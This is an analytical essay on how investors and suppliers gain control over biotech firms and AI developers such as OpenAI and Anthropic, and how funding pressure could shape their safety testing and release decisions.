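In a typical alliance, the pharmaceutical company pays some money upfront, funds the research, and pays more as the drug passes agreed milestones. In return it gets rights to the drug. Nobody can foresee everything that might happen in ten years of research, so the contract also sets out who makes which decisions. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) studied 200 of these contracts from 1980 to 1995 and counted how many of 25 control rights went to the paying company.

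The 25 rights include managing the clinical trials, manufacturing the drug, taking a seat on the smaller company's board and shelving a project. Of the contracts that let the partner shelve projects, 33% also let it delay scientific publications and 17% let it block them. A funder with similar rights over an AI developer's publications could hold back the results of a safety test.

Lerner and Merges were testing a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. To illustrate it, suppose a drug project is worth $100 million if the small company makes the decisions, because it understands the science, and $80 million if the partner makes them. If the small company has control, the two split the $100 million equally. If the partner has control, it gets $65 million and the small company gets $15 million. Control is worth $35 million to the small company but only $15 million to the partner.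 A small company with cash to spare could accept $25 million less at the start in return for keeping control, and both would be better off. A company that needs every dollar to pay its staff can't make that offer, so the partner takes control and the project is worth $20 million less.

The contracts fit this theory fairly well. Lerner and Merges estimated that a company gave up one fewer right for each extra $87 million of shareholders' equity (what it owns minus what it owes). By their estimate, a company with no equity and no patents related to the alliance would give up nine or ten of the 25 rights, and one with $300 million of equity would give up about six. Partners with more cash also tended to get more rights.

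Chance would rarely produce a link this strong between a small company's equity and the control it kept, but equity, patents and the state of the stock market together explained only about 5% of the differences between contracts. Richer companies may also have had better science, which would have helped them bargain. Lerner and Merges' results make that explanation less convincing, because among companies with little money, those with more related patents gave up more rights, even though such patents ought to strengthen a company's position.

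Lerner also studied three companies in detail.

| Alliance | The small company's finances | What the partner got |
|---|---|---|
| ALZA and Ciba-Geigy, 1978 | About $1m in the bank and a shortfall of $2m a month | Eight of eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, a veto over other alliances, and the right to make any ALZA product |
| ImmuLogic and Marion Merrell Dow, 1991 | It had sold shares to the public seven months earlier | Only an equal role in planning US marketing |
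| Repligen and Eli Lilly, 1992 | $33m in cash, well above the average | All marketing decisions; Repligen kept manufacturing and much of the main drug's development |

ALZA had enough money for about two weeks, had broken several loan covenants and couldn't sell shares to the public, so it had almost nothing to bargain with. Ciba-Geigy may also have wanted control because ALZA's managers had directed its research poorly for years. Even with most of the votes, Ciba-Geigy struggled to run the company. ALZA's researchers worked around its managers or ignored their instructions, and in 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back. AI researchers who can easily find other jobs might resist a new controlling investor in the same way, including one that wanted less testing.

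ImmuLogic sold shares before negotiating to avoid ALZA's position. Its managers feared that a partner would drag out the negotiations until the company had almost run out of money. Repligen could afford to accept a lower royalty in return for keeping the manufacturing, though it expected to recover some of the difference through the price it charged Lilly for the drug. But Repligen's control rights didn't guarantee further funding. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 and pulled out three months later.

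Partners also worry that a biotech company might spend one project's funding on another, as Lerner and Malmendier (2005) point out in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*. Funders protect themselves by keeping the right to end the agreement and leave with broad rights to the research. An AI investor could see safety research as a similar diversion of funds, especially if it benefited every developer and not just the one the investor had funded.

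### When share prices are low

ALZA's crisis was partly its own fault, but biotech companies also run short of money at the same time when the stock market is weak for them. In *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (2003), Lerner, Shane and Tsai examined 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995, probably including many that Lerner and Merges used. When small companies could raise little from the stock market, they relied more on alliances, and those alliances were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control.

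The working-paper version, by Lerner and Tsai (2000), reports that alliances did significantly worse if biotech firms signed them in a weak market and gave the partner most of the control. Alliances signed in weak markets were also less likely to lead to an FDA-approved drug, according to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*. When markets recovered, firms were disproportionately likely to renegotiate the weak-market deals that had given the partner most of the control.

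The renegotiations are good evidence that the small companies had given up control because they had no choice. They probably disliked the original terms and renegotiated once they could get funding elsewhere. If partner control had suited those projects, a rise in biotech share prices would have been no reason to change the contracts. Emerson's account of power predicts this kind of change when the weaker side finds an alternative.

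The evidence that market conditions affect who gets control is weaker. Lerner and Merges found that the total number of rights given to partners hardly varied with market conditions. Only the five main rights, which cover trials, manufacturing and marketing, showed a link. Partners got fewer of these after a quarter in which biotech companies had raised a lot of money. A company's own finances seem to predict its contracts better than market conditions do.

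In contrast, Alspaugh's 2011 MIT master's thesis, *The effects of licensing and equity financing cycles on pharmaceutical development*, found that drugs were more likely to advance from the second phase of trials to the third if small companies had licensed them out when share sales were lowest. One explanation is that large companies can pick the best drugs when the sellers have no other source of money. The two results could both be right, because reaching the third phase is not the same as winning approval, and Alspaugh compared drugs by when companies licensed them, without regard to who had control.

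A deal made in a downturn can also turn out well. In 2010 Agios, which had not yet begun work on a drug, sold stock and the rights to some of its future drugs to Celgene, a larger company, for $130 million. BioPharma Dive reports that the money kept Agios alive until investors returned to biotech in 2013, and two of the cancer drugs later won approval. If a company in that position refuses to give up control, it may have to close. A fair test of whether such a deal harms safety at an AI developer would compare it with what happens when a developer shuts down or sells itself.

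### Losses that start in another industry

A company can lose its funding even when its own industry is healthy. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and usually have to decide every year or two whether to invest more. *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (Townsend, 2015) studied companies outside information technology whose venture capital investors had also backed internet companies.

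Townsend found that after internet shares collapsed in 2000, the chances of raising another round fell significantly more for companies that shared an investor with internet companies than for other companies outside information technology. In theory, the collapse could have helped the companies with shared investors, because an investor with a fixed amount left to spend has more for its other companies when one fails. But the investor may also find it harder to raise new money of its own, and in Townsend's study this harm outweighed the benefit.

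These companies might have been weaker to begin with, so Townsend also compared investors in the same company. Suppose only one of a medical company's two investors had a lot of money in internet companies. If the medical company's prospects were poor, both should have lost interest. Townsend found that investors with more exposure to internet companies were less likely to keep funding the company, a difference the company's quality can't explain.

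FTX's failure was a similar shock for Anthropic, since the causes were outside AI. A developer's funding therefore depends partly on what else its investors own.

### Investors who also own a competitor

Some investors stop funding a startup because another of their companies is ahead. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of trials at 481 startups. They found that after a close competitor made progress on a similar drug, a startup was less likely to advance its own drug or raise more venture capital if the two shared a venture capital investor. In their study, 39% of the startups shared an investor with a close competitor.

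Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, which both had obesity drugs in early trials and shared the investor NEA. When Rhythm's drug moved to the second phase of trials in 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Other investors often don't replace the lost funding in such cases.

Suppose two startups are each developing a drug, one of them is sure to reach the market, and the first to do so will earn $400 million. The startup that is behind has a 30% chance of being first, and finishing its trials would cost $100 million. A separate owner would continue the trials, because a 30% chance of $400 million is worth $120 million. An investor that owned both startups would get the $400 million whichever one won, so it would stop the one that is behind and save $100 million.

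Society may gain from this too, because two companies no longer pay for nearly the same research. Li and colleagues found larger effects where research cost more, which fits that explanation. They also found larger effects where there was already less competition, which suggests that investors wanted more market power for the surviving drug. Most startups may still be better off with such investors. Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, studied what happened after American states made it legally safer for investors to back competing companies. Startups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money and failed less often. The two findings are compatible if investors help most of their companies but drop one that falls behind a close rival.

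A company can go further and buy a competitor to close its project. In 2013 Questcor, which had a monopoly with a drug for infantile spasms, bought the American rights to a synthetic rival and didn't develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see how common this was. Among acquired projects, development was 23.4% less likely to continue if the new owner already had a drug that worked in the same way for the same kind of disease. The difference was mostly in markets with few other competitors.

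Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the buyers had bought failing projects or wanted the scientists. The projects had been progressing normally before the purchase, and only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a rival project.

*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, covers individual licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. Its conclusions about motives are more cautious. Of 3,193 deals with enough information, 240 brought together drug projects that could compete. After 89 of these deals, one of the projects stopped without a clear technical or safety reason. Public records rarely showed why, so the 89 cases are suspicious but unproven, and the number of deliberate closures could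 be much lower.

Cloud companies own stakes in AI developers that compete with their own models, so these incentives also exist in AI. A developer that spends longer on safety tests will tend to fall behind, and an investor that also owned a faster developer would then have a financial reason to drop the careful one. But the faster developer would also have one fewer rival and could take more time over its own tests.

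### Less control is not the same as less safety

These studies measure who holds control rights, which projects continue and which drugs succeed. They mostly don't count injured patients. When a partner closes a project, patients may lose a good treatment or escape a dangerous one, and the data would look the same in either case. The evidence that companies short of money give up control is strong, but it doesn't show that patients were less safe as a result.

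Research on weak drugs gives a reason to expect the opposite. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase to the second, but their drugs then did worse. They went ahead with drugs that a larger company would probably have dropped.

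Guedj and Scharfstein found that the pattern was stronger at small companies with large cash reserves. This suggests that a shortage of money isn't the main cause, although a company with one drug may not survive without good news for its investors. They blame managers who didn't want to give up their only promising drug. Those managers had enough money to continue, whereas a poorer company might have had to stop.

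This makes it harder to predict what happens when control passes to a larger partner. A pharmaceutical company with twenty drugs can drop a bad one more easily than a company with only one drug can. A large company that took control of a single-product AI developer might likewise cancel a risky model that the developer's own managers would have released. It would have more reason to do so if an accident could damage its other businesses.

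Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied drug projects whose earlier trials had finished late for reasons that seemed unrelated to the quality of the drug. Companies were much less likely to end these projects afterwards, especially if the chief executive had started the project or had pay that depended heavily on the share price. But the extra commitment didn't predict more adverse effects from the drugs that reached the market.

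The FDA may be the reason, because it can refuse to approve a bad drug that managers keep developing. Their mistake then costs investors money but doesn't reach patients. Most of these drugs may also have been ineffective, and so poor investments, but not especially dangerous. The first explanation gives little reassurance about AI, because a model can reach millions of users without a comparable review.

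### If an AI developer had to raise money in a downturn

If AI developers behave like biotech firms, they would give up more control in a downturn than in a boom, and most of that control would go to a large company with cash. Developers with only a few months of money left would give up the most. The number of months a developer could survive without new money would be a better guide than the dollar figures from biotech, because $87 million is a large sum for a biotech company but trivial for OpenAI. A developer that had raised a lot when investors were eager to buy shares, as ImmuLogic did and Anthropic has done, could refuse terms that ALZA had to accept.

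The important rights would be those to set release dates, decide which research continues and limit what the developer may publish. A large partner might ask for them purely to protect its investment, so their effect on safety would depend on what the partner wanted. A partner that needed revenue quickly could bring a release date forward and shorten testing, while one with a valuable reputation could delay a launch to protect it.

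An AI downturn could also be worse for developers than a biotech downturn was for small drug companies. When biotech shares fell, pharmaceutical companies still earned money from selling medicines. Chip and cloud companies make some of their sales to AI developers, so they could lose revenue as well as the value of their investments. Any company that could still afford to rescue a developer would face fewer competing offers.

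Developers could try to buy back their control when markets recovered, as biotech companies did, but some safety losses would be harder to reverse. A developer that regained the right to decide when to release its models under a new contract still couldn't recall a model that other people had already downloaded, and a research team that left during the downturn might not come back.

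## Did OpenAI's investors change who controls it?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. In general, only a director or a state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's board for neglecting that purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. By late 2026 Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank had put well over $100 billion into OpenAI's business. The nonprofit still appoints the directors, so the investors haven't taken formal control, but that doesn't settle how freely the nonprofit can use its power.

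### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit received only about $135 million. Elon Musk gave less than $45 million of that, according to OpenAI. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. OpenAI says that Musk then wanted either majority ownership and control of a for-profit version or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and that he left in February 2018 after the other founders refused. In 2024 Musk, who by then owned a competitor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft.

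If OpenAI's account is right, its first serious dispute with a funder ended with the funder leaving and the nonprofit keeping control. But OpenAI still needed money. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could sell investors a share of its future profits. Each investor's return was capped at up to 100 times the investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors on its website to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Most staff moved to the for-profit arm and received equity in it, so they stood to gain from the company's growth.

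### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it got an exclusive licence to the technology behind GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. It invested a further $10 billion in January 2023. According to press reports, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that, up to a cap.

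Microsoft got no vote and no seat on OpenAI's board. Its licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, so it could formally deny the company's largest investor access to the most valuable product.

The board would have found that hard in practice, because OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss calls money, computing power and knowledge informal levers of control. He argues that even directors who care only about the public interest may give in to an investor if the company would otherwise fail.

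### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had lost their seats.

Microsoft learned of the dismissal just before the public did. Late on Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who had resigned in protest, would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

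On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and a Microsoft executive publicly offered to match their pay.

Microsoft's offer made it easy for employees to leave OpenAI, but the company would empty only if they accepted. The employees also had money at stake, because an investment firm was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an engineer had $3 million of shares to sell. If the company fell apart, she would lose the $3 million whether she stayed or left. Signing the letter might prevent that, and she risked little because she had a job waiting at Microsoft. Many employees were also loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody had explained his dismissal to them.

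Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much easier to believe, because Microsoft could keep them together and already had a licence to OpenAI's models. Without the offer, they could still have threatened to join other AI companies, some of which were already trying to recruit them, but they would have had to split up and start again without the models. The threat probably did more than the offer to change the directors' minds, since replacing nine-tenths of the staff would have been far harder than replacing the chief executive.

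*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for suppliers and workers who also have a large stake in a company's profits. The chapter adapts a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about publicly traded companies, in which a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to drop some costly social aim. Each small shareholder takes the money, knowing that one vote won't decide the outcome. Boards expect this and drop the aim themselves to keep the bidder away. OpenAI was protected from such a takeover because nobody could buy control of the nonprofit. But the chapter argues that by giving equity to people it couldn't replace, OpenAI created superstakeholders who were more dangerous to its mission than ordinary shareholders.

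### The directors' reason

The directors' announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but did not say they were stopping a dangerous product. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

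So investors did not overrule a safety decision. The reversal still matters for safety, because part-time directors can enforce a promise to test models only if the chief executive tells them the truth about the tests. Weiss notes that outside directors usually know less about a company than insiders do, so they can make poor decisions for good reasons. OpenAI's board gave staff and investors no examples of what Altman had done. If it had published Toner's list on the first day, some of the 700 might not have signed.

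Most of the new directors had held senior positions in government or the technology industry. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. That left Microsoft with no more formal control than it had before Altman's dismissal. But any director who considers dismissing Altman again knows that most of the directors who did so in 2023 lost their seats.

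### Money with a deadline

OpenAI's next investors asked it to change its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, these investors could take their money back, or have it turned into debt, if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

SoftBank set a shorter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Together the two conditions put up to $26.6 billion at risk, about twice OpenAI's revenue for 2025. Both required OpenAI to give up some of the structure it had advertised as a safeguard, even though they weren't about safety.

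The investors may not have meant to carry out these threats. In October 2025 OpenAI's employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion, so an investor from 2024 who asked for a refund would have given up a stake that had more than doubled in value. SoftBank had agreed its price in March and would also have lost by refusing to pay. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) records a gain of ¥1,176 billion, or about $8 billion, on its right to make the follow-on investment. SoftBank had made that gain by the end of September 2025, a month before OpenAI restructured. It might have used a missed deadline to bargain for better terms, but it had little reason to withdraw.

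OpenAI's managers also wanted the restructuring, because ordinary shares would be easier to sell in later rounds. The investors' conditions may have sped up a change the managers would have made anyway. The conditions also let the managers argue to the nonprofit's board that refusing to restructure could cost OpenAI half of its largest funding round.

### What the restructuring settled

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have owned shares in the new company without controlling it. The following April, a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Both had authority to review it because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

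The investors' deadline probably helped the attorneys general. OpenAI could have fought them in court, but a case that ran past December would have put the second half of SoftBank's round at risk. Microsoft gained from the deadline too, because its existing contracts gave it a say in any restructuring.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

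| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's share | Whatever exceeded the caps | 26%, plus more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Microsoft's licence | Excluded AGI, as judged by the nonprofit's board | Covers models and products until 2032, including after AGI; an independent panel must confirm any claim to have reached AGI |
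| Microsoft's cloud business with OpenAI | First refusal on new computing capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services |

Investors won the right to unlimited profits and dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Microsoft gave up its privileged position as a supplier to OpenAI. In return, it got a very large order and a licence that the nonprofit's board could no longer end by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

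Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps had let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion of the company's value. If OpenAI ended up worth exactly $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but its new 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, compared with $2.6 trillion from the new stake. Leaving aside the extra shares and any dilution, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit at any value above about $1.35 trillion.

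The attorneys general got several promises on safety in return for not opposing the restructuring:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit keeps a safety and security committee that can demand changes or stop a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, where he can only observe.
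- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The power to stop a release is more specific than anything in the 2019 structure, and the committee can use it without dismissing anyone. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive may accept a delayed product. The attorneys general could also sue OpenAI if it broke these promises.

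The separation between the two boards is weaker. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's chair was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. The other directors therefore had to balance shareholders' interests against the mission as members of the company's board and supervise that balance as members of the nonprofit's. If the committee stopped a release and the delay threatened the company's next funding round or the value of its employees' shares, the committee would still face the pressure that defeated the board in 2023.

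### How SoftBank paid for its stake

After OpenAI completed its restructuring, SoftBank paid the rest of its 2025 investment in December. Two months later, it promised $30 billion of the $122 billion round, subject to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI no longer had to change its structure to get the money, but SoftBank had to borrow much of it.

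In March 2026 five banks agreed to lend SoftBank up to $40 billion without collateral until 25 March 2027, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group to Get 40 B. Dlrs for Investment in OpenAI* (2026). The bridge loan was meant to cover its investment in OpenAI until SoftBank found longer-term money. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records that on 1 July SoftBank borrowed $10 billion of this loan and paid OpenAI the same amount. If the banks had been unable to lend that week, OpenAI might have had to wait for its money.

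The $10 billion loan tied to SoftBank's OpenAI shares took longer to arrange. It is a margin loan, so SoftBank must add cash or repay early if the shares fall too far. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, reports that SoftBank cut the amount it was seeking to as little as $6 billion in May because several lenders didn't want to rely on shares with no market price. The talks then stalled. In July SoftBank offered to guarantee the loan itself, and in August it got the full $10 billion.

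The guarantee suggests that the lenders were cautious. SoftBank had already borrowed $20 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm, and it says it isn't liable for that debt if the shares don't cover it, according to iTiger's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*. 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026) quotes an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P who considered Arm's credit sound but OpenAI's very fragile.

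| SoftBank loan | Amount | What lenders can claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March 2026 | Up to $40bn | No particular assets | March 2027, but SoftBank planned to repay it in September 2026 |
| Margin loan, August 2026 | $10bn | OpenAI shares and SoftBank's guarantee | 2028 |
| Bank loan, September 2026 | $11.87bn | Terms not public | 2028 |

In August SoftBank still faced a large repayment in March 2027, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). A month later about 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, more than the $10 billion it had first sought. SoftBank then said it would repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports. That removed its most pressing deadline in 2027, but largely by taking on other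 debt. It was also considering selling $10 billion to $20 billion of high-risk bonds. Its interest costs had already doubled in a year, to ¥265.8 billion (about $1.7 billion) in the quarter to June.

A public offering by OpenAI would help SoftBank, which could then easily sell some of its OpenAI shares or borrow against them on better terms. That September, Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it was dealing with safety concerns. SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, after the interview. SoftBank, a major funder, thus had a strong reason to object to a decision that OpenAI had justified by safety, but OpenAI went ahead with it. SoftBank had already signed a contract to make its last payment, which it made in October.

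The delay is some evidence that a developer doesn't have to do what its funders want, but the evidence is weaker because safety was not clearly the only reason for it. 金融界 had mentioned reports in early August that the offering might slip to 2027. Investors were questioning OpenAI's valuation at the time. OpenAI could also afford to wait, since it raised another $11 billion in November.

### If SoftBank defaulted

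SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth $89.6 billion at the end of June, or about $110 billion with the two later payments added at cost. That is eleven times its $10 billion margin loan, but SoftBank could have trouble long before its shares were worth less than the loan. Suppose it had pledged $40 billion of shares and had to keep them worth at least 2.5 times the debt. If OpenAI's value halved, the pledged shares would be worth $20 billion, and SoftBank would have to repay $2 billion at once or add cash. It could probably find $2 billion, but its other AI investments might have fallen at the same time, and other lenders might also be asking for money.

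If SoftBank couldn't pay, its lenders would be in much the same position as FTX's estate was with Anthropic. They could sell the pledged shares, subject to any transfer limits, but would have no claim on OpenAI's cash, models or computers. They also couldn't cancel SoftBank's investment, which it had paid in full by October, or appoint directors, a power that belongs to the nonprofit. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10 billion of shares would be 0.8% of the company, below the 2% that shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation must together hold to sue over its public purpose.

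OpenAI would be hurt mainly in its next funding round. For example, it might want to raise $40 billion while SoftBank's lenders are selling $20 billion of OpenAI shares and investors are willing to buy $50 billion in total at the current price. If the lenders sold first, only $30 billion would be left for OpenAI, which would have to accept a lower price or raise a quarter less than planned. It would also have lost SoftBank as a buyer, which supplied about a quarter of the $122 billion round. Some computing capacity could also arrive late, because a SoftBank company is building a data centre for OpenAI in Texas.

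A funding shortage would not directly weaken the safety committee's right to stop a release, but it would make using that right riskier for the company. If OpenAI had six months of cash left and a new model was the best way to attract investors, a three-month delay could stop it from raising money in time. The committee might then approve a release that it would have stopped a year earlier. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which already sell OpenAI computing power or chips, would be the most likely to rescue it. They could ask for exclusive supply contracts or wider licences, as Microsoft did in 2019 and 2020, without changing the nonprofit's right to appoint directors.

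## What power do Amazon and Google have over Anthropic?

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, together held 28% of its shares, but none of those shares carried a vote. Any power they have over its safety decisions must therefore come mainly from their other contracts with the company, many of which Anthropic had to publish before it could sell stock to the public.

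### What they own

Anthropic's final prospectus lists Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, Lichtenberg reports. At the offering price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for them.

Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its convertible notes, but its contract bars conversions that would take the stake above 12%. The notes carry $6.2 billion of principal and convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share, according to capefearadvisors. Because of the cap, Amazon received only 293 million of those shares at the offering. The other 1.55 billion were worth about $128 billion.

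Amazon's 14.6% stake exceeds the 12% cap, so the cap probably applies to a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's stake was 10.7% on the widest count that capefearadvisors gives. The leftover notes convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that remain at maturity. Their principal is only about $5.2 billion, so Amazon has a strong reason to convert them before then. Amazon could have waived the cap for the offering but chose not to, which suggests that the cap suits it for now.

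Google's stake includes shares from the $26.0 billion private sale to suppliers that accompanied the offering.

| Buyer | Amount | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn | Cloud computing and its own AI chips |
| NVIDIA | $10.0bn | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5bn | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0bn | AI chips for lease |
| Microsoft | $1.0bn | Cloud computing |
| Micron | $1.0bn | Memory for AI chips |
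| TSMC's investment arm | $0.5bn | Chip manufacturing |

Together these purchases came to only 2.4% of the company, so the shares would have given the buyers little influence even with votes. AMD's purchase partly fulfilled a promise in its July supply contract to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock. Anthropic had in effect bought chips and raised money in the same negotiation, so a dispute with AMD over one is more likely to affect the other.

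### What a shareholder without votes can do

Delaware law lets even non-voting shareholders vote on charter changes that would specifically harm their class of shares. Amazon and Google probably hold most of Anthropic's non-voting class, so together they could block such a change. This vote protects their investment but gives them no say over when Anthropic releases a model.

Amazon and Google also each own enough stock to sue if they think the directors have failed to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. A lawsuit over a delayed release would probably fail, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

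Amazon and Google could also sell their shares. Anthropic's non-voting shares generally gain votes when an outsider buys them, but a buyer of Amazon's whole stake still couldn't outvote the founders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board. Anthropic might worry more about the share price. Amazon's stake was worth much more than the public offering had raised, and selling it quickly could make it expensive for Anthropic to raise money again. Amazon would also lose heavily, because the price would fall while it was still selling.

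Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock, and Apple made Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers. Apple badly needed Microsoft to keep making Office for the Mac, so Microsoft didn't need a vote to get what it wanted. Anthropic needs computing power and access to customers from Amazon and Google, which could give the two companies similar influence.

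### Computing bills that arrive whatever Anthropic sells

Anthropic has committed to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing power from Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion from Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Spread evenly, the two minimums come to about $2.3 billion a month. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the minimums would equal about two-fifths of revenue. The early payments will probably be smaller, since Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity.

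Delaying a release doesn't trigger a penalty under these minimums, but it postpones revenue that Anthropic would have used to pay them. Suppose a new model would raise monthly revenue from $6 billion to $7 billion, and Anthropic tests it for three more months. Anthropic would give up $3 billion of revenue and still owe Google and Amazon about $7 billion for those months.

In late 2026, Anthropic could easily have absorbed the revenue lost during three months of testing. Mowshowitz's figure for its cash in October, plus the proceeds of the two share sales, comes to at least $238 billion, and the loss would have been little more than 1% of that. If Anthropic had only $5 billion left, the same three months of testing could leave it unable to pay its staff.

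The minimums also make profits more sensitive to revenue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year later, that spending was 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had committed to in advance. Falling revenue can have the opposite effect. For example, a company with revenue of 100 and computing costs of 55 has 45 left for everything else, including staff, safety research and profit. If its revenue falls by 10% and its computing costs don't change, it has 35 left, which is 22% less.

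Minimum spending commitments can make safety work cheaper in one respect. If Anthropic delays a model and has already paid for the chips that would have served its customers, using those chips to test the model costs almost nothing extra. A developer that rented chips by the hour would save money by switching them off. The commitments therefore strain a developer's overall budget more than its supply of computing power for tests.

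Anthropic has few ways out of these contracts. It can end its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). If Anthropic decided to slow down, it would still have to pay, because that decision isn't a breach by the supplier. Anthropic has more freedom with some of its other commitments. Of the $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments listed in an early November filing, $213.8 billion, or about 24%, had cancellation rights or unmet preconditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

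The contracts would make it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise to pause for a long time than a promise to spend a few more weeks on tests. If Anthropic stopped releasing new models for a year because they had passed a danger threshold, it would still owe Google and Amazon about $28 billion in minimum payments, at the average rate. It could still sell its existing models, but customers might leave for newer ones.

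### Customers who buy through the cloud companies

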